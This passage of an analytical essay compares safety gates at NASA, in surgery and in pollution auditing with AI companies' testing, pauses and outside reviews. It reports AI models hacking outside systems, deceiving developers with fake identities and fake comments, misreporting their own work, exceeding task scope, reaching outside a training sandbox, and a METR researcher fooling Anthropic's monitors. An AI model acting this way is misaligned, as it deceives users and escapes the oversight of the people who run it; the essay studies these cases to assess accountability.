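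Vaughan replies that even NASA's most outspoken critics did not accuse anyone of knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the comparison of the repeated flights to Russian roulette made by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, because analysis and successful flights had convinced engineers as well as managers that flying was safe. But people can sincerely believe something partly because it suits them, and Vaughan accepts that production pressure shaped people's judgement before they consciously weighed anything.

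Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but objects that following the rules does not prove good faith. He also says that she seems to have had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than they appeared. The commission's documents support him, because they show that at least two engineers there had not come to regard the seal damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a vice-president in writing that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October a colleague opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team working on the seals.

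Normalisation explains the years of gradual acceptance well. It explains the night before the launch less well, because managers overruled experts who objected. The difference affects the remedy. A threat of punishment may restrain a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but it does little to restrain people who believe they are complying. They are more likely to change what they do if someone compares the current damage with the original standard, under which gas was never to reach the rings. NASA apparently did not learn this lesson. It lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam struck a wing, and the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

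### What 24 safe flights could prove

Mulloy defended his position partly by pointing out that NASA had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. Suppose each flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that is still consistent with this record at 95 percent confidence, one sets the expression equal to 0.05:

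(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12.

The record therefore could not rule out a loss rate of almost 12 percent. A shuttle that failed once in 25 flights on average would still have had a 38 percent chance of completing all 24. Feynman reported that NASA's estimates of the loss rate ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Supporting the managers' figure at the same confidence would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

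Even the 12 percent limit holds only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. None of the 24 had launched below 53°F, so they provided no direct evidence about a launch near freezing. Counting only losses also left out the seven flights that had come back with damage to the joints between segments. That damage was stronger evidence of danger than the absence of disasters was of safety.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to such lucky escapes. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, escaped failure by luck or failed. Participants, including NASA staff, rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one and much better than the one whose mission failed.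 An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote some of them because they were lucky.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a likely dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who weren't told. They knew the odds of damage but felt that the risk was lower. No lives or careers were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real launches. But the participants also had no customer to please, so the experiment isolates the effect of past success from that pressure, which the Challenger history cannot do.

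In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that a lucky escape made people more cautious when the account stressed how close the harm had come, and less cautious when it stressed that nothing bad had happened. Thiokol's reports contained both messages, since they recorded that gas had passed the first ring and that the second had held. By the time it reached senior managers, an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage had become a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

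### The surgical checklist

NASA's reviewers did at least examine data on the boosters. A gate can also wear down because people do less and less of the check while the records still show it as complete. The evidence for this from hospitals is unusually good, because researchers have measured both how teams use a safety checklist and how many patients die.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, split among pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and the sponge count. The checklist is a self-cleared gate because the people who want to begin operating also declare it complete.

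*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. There was no control group, so other improvements at the time could have contributed, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The fall in the death rate is also based on small numbers, about 56 deaths before and 32 after.

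Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain, and complications barely changed. The checklist may have helped, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, but they rule out an improvement like that of 2009, when deaths fell by almost half.

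Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations. Such figures can be badly misleading, as Levy, Senter and colleagues showed in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), a study of an American children's hospital. In all 142 operations they watched, the team was recorded as having completed the checks before the first incision, but no team had carried out all 13 items, and the average was four.

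Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety pioneer, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario result probably reflected poor implementation. Ticking a box protects a patient only if the team does what the item calls for. Teams also need training, local support and time to change their habits. The hospitals in the 2009 study had help from researchers, while many in Ontario were complying with an order.

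Deaths fell by about 47 percent in the 2009 study and by about 8 percent in Ontario. If the checklist works equally well everywhere, but only when a team performs it properly, a rough estimate is that teams in Ontario did so in fewer than one operation in five. That is conceivable given what Levy and colleagues saw. But the true share could be much higher if the 2009 study overstated the benefit or if Ontario's hospitals were already doing much of what the checklist requires.

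The implementation argument becomes impossible to refute if its supporters infer poor use from every disappointing result, so they need to measure use separately from deaths. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017), a study of hospitals in South Carolina, came somewhat closer to doing this. In the 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme, the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent between 2010 and 2013. In the others it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. Hospitals that volunteer for and finish such a programme are probably better managed than the rest, so the training may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a mandate backed by self-reported completion appears to achieve much less than a programme that staff have chosen and practised.

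### Late and hurried tests at AI companies

AI companies have provided far less data, but some of their lapses are on record. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, though it said it had used the extra days to improve the tests. It also acknowledged that some tests might have underestimated its models because staff had not used standard techniques for getting the best performance from them.

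The delay hardly mattered to safety. The underused techniques were potentially more serious, because they could have made a dangerous model look harmless. A small delay is dangerous mainly because it becomes the starting point for the next one. If a team let the three-month interval grow by three days each round, it would reach about four months after ten rounds, though no single extension would seem worth objecting to. Anthropic instead changed the interval through a formal revision, which outsiders could read and criticise.

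OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. According to their sources, OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI did complete the tests, and a company representative said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. But when a company schedules the party before the results are in, its testers know which result everyone expects, and OpenAI would have had very little time to investigate a bad one.

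In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that staff and outside testers were getting only days to assess new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that software can run, but less so for tests that depend on people gradually discovering what a model can do.

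By a rough calculation, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to find as many faults in a week as they used to find in six months. If they find half of the remaining faults in each month of work, they will find 98 percent in six months but only 15 percent in a week. Automation that made them four times as fast would raise the week's share to nearly half. Real faults do not surface so regularly, but judging by these figures, a company that claims such efficiency should publish how long its testers took to find the serious faults in earlier models.

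Public evidence about 2026 is less complete. Testers were short of time for parts of their work on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models should give its testers more time. Companies rarely publish when testing of the final version began and ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the industry as a whole is allowing less time than in 2025.

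This is why a small breach that a company discloses is less worrying than a similar one that it keeps quiet. Disclosure lets other people check whether the breach was harmless. It also reminds them of the original rule, so they can compare the next lapse with that rule rather than with the last exception. The public learned about the GPT-4o testing week only because employees talked to reporters. If they had kept silent, a week might have become the normal length of a test without anyone outside the company knowing it had ever been longer.

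But disclosure can also become routine. NASA's managers mentioned O-ring erosion at several high-level reviews, each time assuring the people listening that it was acceptable, and those people let the flights continue. A company could similarly publish a list of lapses every year and say that each posed minimal risk. Readers would learn more if it also reported how often each kind of lapse had happened before, and if someone outside the responsible team decided how many were too many.

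## Self-cleared gates that stopped or delayed AI models

AI companies have sometimes stopped work at gates that nobody outside the company enforced. Most of the known cases date from the second half of 2026, after several companies' models broke into other people's systems that summer. These cases are the best evidence that a self-cleared gate can bind the company that controls it, although the written rule sometimes had less to do with the decision to stop than it first appears.

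### OpenAI's pause and the Astra model

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Astra, the large model that OpenAI was preparing for release in mid-2026, had no part in the attack. OpenAI responded by cutting off research models that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by 30 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the breach forced a pause in training.

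A week later, on 6 August, OpenAI concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's frontier safety policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The company therefore tightened the controls on Astra and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

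This was a more convincing show of caution than the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which required little sacrifice because the safeguards against misuse were ready. In August the safeguards for a Critical model were not ready, so taking the same approach to uncertainty delayed the company's next major product. However, the halt was only partial. OpenAI announced stricter controls at the same time as the finding, so it could keep its promise to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and still continue any work that met them.

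The two-week training pause is weaker evidence for the written gate, because OpenAI began it in response to the hack, apparently before it had the test results for Astra. The finding on Astra led OpenAI to pause non-compliant work, add monitoring and delay the release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the training pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns. If so, the company's first such halt was a response to an accident.

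On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold and that many smaller research tasks remained paused. It estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. With a fixed supply of computing power, a ten-week job consisting entirely of monitored activity would take twelve weeks, a delay as long as the two-week pause. The overhead on a real training run is smaller, because some steps need no monitoring, but it recurs with every run. Outside experts told Forlini that computing for the investigation of the hack alone had probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars.

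### How OpenAI cleared Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), in which it judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that the company's safeguards were good enough to release the model.

The evidence for the first judgement was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. When experts tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, it escaped the browser's protections and went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

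The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59 percent. Someone who made ten independent attempts against Astra would still have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Against Sol, success would have been almost certain. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also used separate classifiers to block dangerous requests, investigated suspicious accounts, and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

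Astra did better in tests of whether it would misbehave on its own. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July hack and planted tempting targets around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but because the tests were modelled on the July hack, they mainly show whether the same accident would happen again.

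*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports less reassuring results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the released model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some runs it created fake identities to deceive developers, and in others it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Both OpenAI's results and the institute's may be accurate, since the tests differed, but then OpenAI's tests were too narrow to support its description of Astra as its most aligned model to date.

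A second incident occurred on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An AI agent exploited a badly configured address system in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this was such an alert, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

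OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The monitoring it had added in August proved useful, but the isolation it had relied on when it resumed training was not good enough. It is unclear whether an outside reviewer would have found the hole, since OpenAI was already using its strongest models to attack its defences.

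### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, and Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had performed poorly on tests of alignment and had become worse than its predecessor in two respects:

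- **Deception:** it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- **Scope:** it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain gave the public explanation, although under OpenAI's policy its leadership makes the final decision on releases. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

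The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's release gate had changed since the GPT-4o episode. At that time, OpenAI used deception tests mainly to track progress. It later promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even if other results looked good, and it kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable and apparently close to ready.

The cancellation also hurt OpenAI, because the news broke the day before its developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. But GPT-6 Astra was already out, and OpenAI intended to build later versions from the same base model, so it gave up only an improvement to its product line. Testers who compare a model with its predecessor will catch deterioration, but they may accept faults that the predecessor already had. The UK institute's findings about GPT-6 Astra, published on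 the day of the cancellation, concerned a model that had passed.

OpenAI described its approach to releases more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Before a general release, it runs more alignment and safety tests than for internal use, retests the model's resistance to automated attacks, and publishes the results in a system card. For the most capable models, it also adds outside testing and re-examines alerts from when only staff used the model.

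That last step is valuable because real work can expose behaviour that artificial tests miss. It also puts staff and internal systems at risk first, since models at that stage can use the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. A list of required checks doesn't specify which results are bad enough to stop a release. OpenAI had gone further for training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on the day of the cancellation. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each senior leader who reviews a run's safety case can veto the run, though the company was still putting these rules into practice.

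### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A gate can also work without delaying a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards in place, as its policy required once the company could not show that the model was unlikely to help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The rule had its main effect in the months before launch, when staff knew what they would need to have ready.

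Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who later led the rewrite of the policy, describes that effect in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak for weapons work than they would have been without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous help, largely because the policy created pressure for them.

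Once the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into the company's products, keep them cheap and fast, and update them as the products changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and many saw the danger differently. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that without such a goal, only some teams would have done their part, and the protection would have been weak because so many parts had to work at once.

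He is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model's very large files harder to steal. But he worries that this focus distracted from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky helped to invent such policies, so he has reason to see benefits in them, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one. His account is credible partly because he admits these doubts and names specific work that the rule prompted. He also noticed that the urgency disappeared once ASL-3 was in place, and that the next level's goals seemed "daunting and abstract".

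### A training delay without an accident

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it then had, and particularly wanted time to improve the protection of its model files. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

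The delay went beyond what Anthropic's policy appears to require. Since February, the company has promised to delay development only in limited circumstances, chiefly when no rival is close behind or when all its close rivals are demonstrably safer. Amodei described a close race, and nothing suggests that every competitor had contained the risk. Anthropic's decision to pause after dropping its commitment to do so supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without binding itself in advance, but it also leaves outsiders with no rule for predicting the next pause.

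*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Lifland considers this figure slightly too low. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run will start later but with better methods.

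In the same model, a shorter delay matters much more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. If it continued this practice as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period applies to each new model and slows the process by which models help build their successors, whereas that process continues during a late training run.

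These estimates matter a great deal to anyone who wants more time before dangerous systems exist, but they are less useful for judging whether the gate worked. Anthropic's stated purpose was to have better protections before training began, and a delay that achieves this has succeeded even if capabilities arrive only two days later. What happens in January will be a better sign. If the run starts before the security work is finished, Anthropic will have paused for six weeks without being bound by the higher standard.

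### What the stops have in common

| Decision | Followed a recent accident | A published rule or promise called for it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | None that Karnofsky mentions | Yes | Classifiers and security controls, ready at launch |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Yes | Not clearly | Isolation and monitoring, within weeks |
| Controls on Astra, August 2026 | Yes, involving another model | Yes | The same, with stronger refusals |
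| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, September 2026 | Yes, several | Yes, after the GPT-4o episode | Later versions from the same base model |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No, according to Amodei | No | Better security and alignment, expected by January |

Three of the five decisions followed an accident, and three rested on a published rule or promise, but neither seems to be necessary. In every case, the company could see a fix that would take weeks or months, and it could tolerate the wait. OpenAI still had other models to sell, and Anthropic expected to lose six weeks in a race measured in months. In the incentive model, *D* was modest. When Anthropic faced a requirement for security against state-backed thieves, which might have taken years to meet, it rewrote the requirement. These cases fit the idea that such gates hold when the company can tolerate what passing them honestly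 requires, though five cases are too few to establish a general law.

Government attention probably made companies more willing to stop or delay models in 2026. In August, American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. A company that expects regulation has more to lose from another accident, and may hope that restraint will lead to gentler rules. This doesn't show that the concern inside the companies was insincere, but they made these decisions when stopping was unusually attractive.

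Because of that timing, a stop is weaker evidence that the company would stop another launch. Suppose that after results like those for GPT-6.1 Astra, a company with a firm gate would cancel the launch nine times in ten, and a company with a weak gate three times in ten. An observer who initially thought both equally likely should put the chance of a firm gate at 75 percent after a cancellation. But if the summer's accidents would have led even a company with a weak gate to cancel six times in ten, the chance rises only to 60 percent.

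Outsiders also see only the stops that companies announce or reporters uncover. A team may delay a model without saying so, or release one whose results should have stopped it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Settling how often each happens would require a complete list of tests, bad results and decisions.

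### Whether the companies deserve credit

The day after the cancellation, Jackson wrote in the publication Transformer that OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" but that a private company should not be making such decisions. Some of Jackson's reasons concern OpenAI itself, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The broader objection applies to any developer, because having the best model on the market is worth a great deal and a rival may take advantage of a delay. Companies that have fallen behind have even more reason to ignore safety concerns, and a good decision by OpenAI does not restrain them.

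One can accept that objection and still credit the decision, because crediting one decision doesn't require trusting the next. If the public treats a cancelled launch as a publicity stunt, the company bears all the losses from stopping and gains nothing in reputation, which makes the next cancellation less likely. The stunt theory is also weak here. Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety, and a company seeking attention could have found a less damaging way to get it than withdrawing a product just before its own conference.

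Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the extra time to put serious controls in place. Amodei now accepts part of this argument. In the essay that disclosed Anthropic's delay, he proposed that the government should be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports the proposal but expects the judgement calls to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

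## Outside reviewers and what makes them independent

Moving a safety gate from the team to an outside reviewer may not make it stricter if the reviewer depends on the team for work. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed the auditors' terms at about half of 473 industrial plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

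### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

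The experiment changed four things for the treated plants:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings.
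- **Incentive pay:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20 percent chance of a back-check on each reading is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks are independent and an auditor invents ten readings, the chance that someone will repeat at least one of them is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

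Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors at these plants had reported 93 percent of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, most of them just under it. The back-checks found 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limits, but only 56 percent were. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limits, about a third of all passes were false. Under the new terms, the gap between reported and actual pass rates shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, and by the same calculation one pass in twelve was false.

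Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported more violations at the treated plants than at the others. The improvement therefore did not come merely from bringing in more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others, mainly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was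 below one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced assignment, payment and back-checks together, so they could not measure what each contributed. Incentive pay came later, and reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when it began, which suggests that it had a separate effect. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since unsupervised auditors could simply have kept the money. They tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

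### Which parts would work for AI

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. AI developers could be an exception if a public body chose their reviewers and paid them from a pool funded by all developers. The pool would have to pay enough for thorough work, or reviewers would cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. A reviewer with, say, a single three-year term at an AI company could learn its systems without having to please the company to get another term.

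Back-checks would be harder to copy. A pollutant has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney. They could honestly disagree about a model's abilities, because its score depends on the tools and effort that go into the test. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made a program 190 times faster with one set of surrounding software and 427 times faster with another. If reviewers earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have reason to use the company's own set-up. A second team could more usefully check whether the reviewer ran the tests it listed and whether the records support the reported scores.

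Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. A reviewer of AI companies might complete only two large reviews a year. If each review had a 20 percent chance of being checked, the reviewer would have only a 36 percent chance of facing any check that year, so a second team would probably have to check every major review.

The regulator's powers also mattered, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Even so, roughly three plants in ten submitted none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old arrangement, especially dirty plants were among them. AI companies mostly face no such threat if they refuse a review.

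### How METR gets access

METR, which has reviewed several companies' models and risk assessments, receives donations, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). These make it less dependent on fees than an ordinary auditor, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

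The companies had no right to approve the public report. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish certain evaluations, so this change made it more independent. But each company could still decide which of its non-public information METR disclosed, and could withdraw without public notice at any time before approving that information for the report.

An industry can look safer than it is if companies can withdraw from a review without readers knowing. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 companies and finds serious problems at five. If three of those five withdraw, readers see two bad results among 17 companies, or 12 percent instead of 25. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but readers would not know if one had. METR could solve this by naming the participants at the start.

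METR also disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, as long as the reviewer is equally strict about weak claims in a company's favour. Most auditors would not volunteer this much about their own compromises. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

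The same relationships give METR access that an unwelcome inspector might not get. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes, which is reassuring as long as models plan in reasoning that a monitor can read. A reviewer who saw only Anthropic's description of the monitors could not have found this out. A member of Anthropic's staff started the collaboration, so it depended on the company's goodwill.

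METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report had a narrower scope, because METR examined the company's argument instead of building its own. METR saw non-public material and published its doubts about the evidence. It also promised to publish another review if Anthropic's revisions changed its opinion. But the criticism came months after the model's release, so it could not have delayed the release.

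Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR's May review covered only the February report's section on automated research. If reviews happen only by agreement with the company, the company can steer reviewers towards the sections it is most confident about, whereas the trustees could choose a section for other reasons.

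### What laws and agreements require

As of early December 2026, the main rules in the United States and Europe let the developer choose the reviewer. The table includes the Gujarat experiment for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who sees the result | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The regulator and the plant | Possible closure or loss of utilities |
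| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer decides | The public, in summary | Nothing automatic; fines for breaking the law or the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | The developer decides | The public and the state, in part | Nothing automatic; fines for violations |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Normally the developer | The EU's AI Office | More safeguards; possible fines or restrictions under the AI Act |
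| White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | Repairs by the developer; no penalty |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses outside assessors, and must state in its report on a new model how far they were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A framework may contain little, as shown by the separate, less detailed document Anthropic wrote for California.

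New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

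Fines of that size could change a company's decisions. In the example that introduced the incentive model, the team proceeds unless the chance of failure is above 10 percent. If its company had a turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum fine would be 600 million. The threshold would fall to 1.4 percent if every failure led to that fine, and to about 6 percent if only one in ten did.

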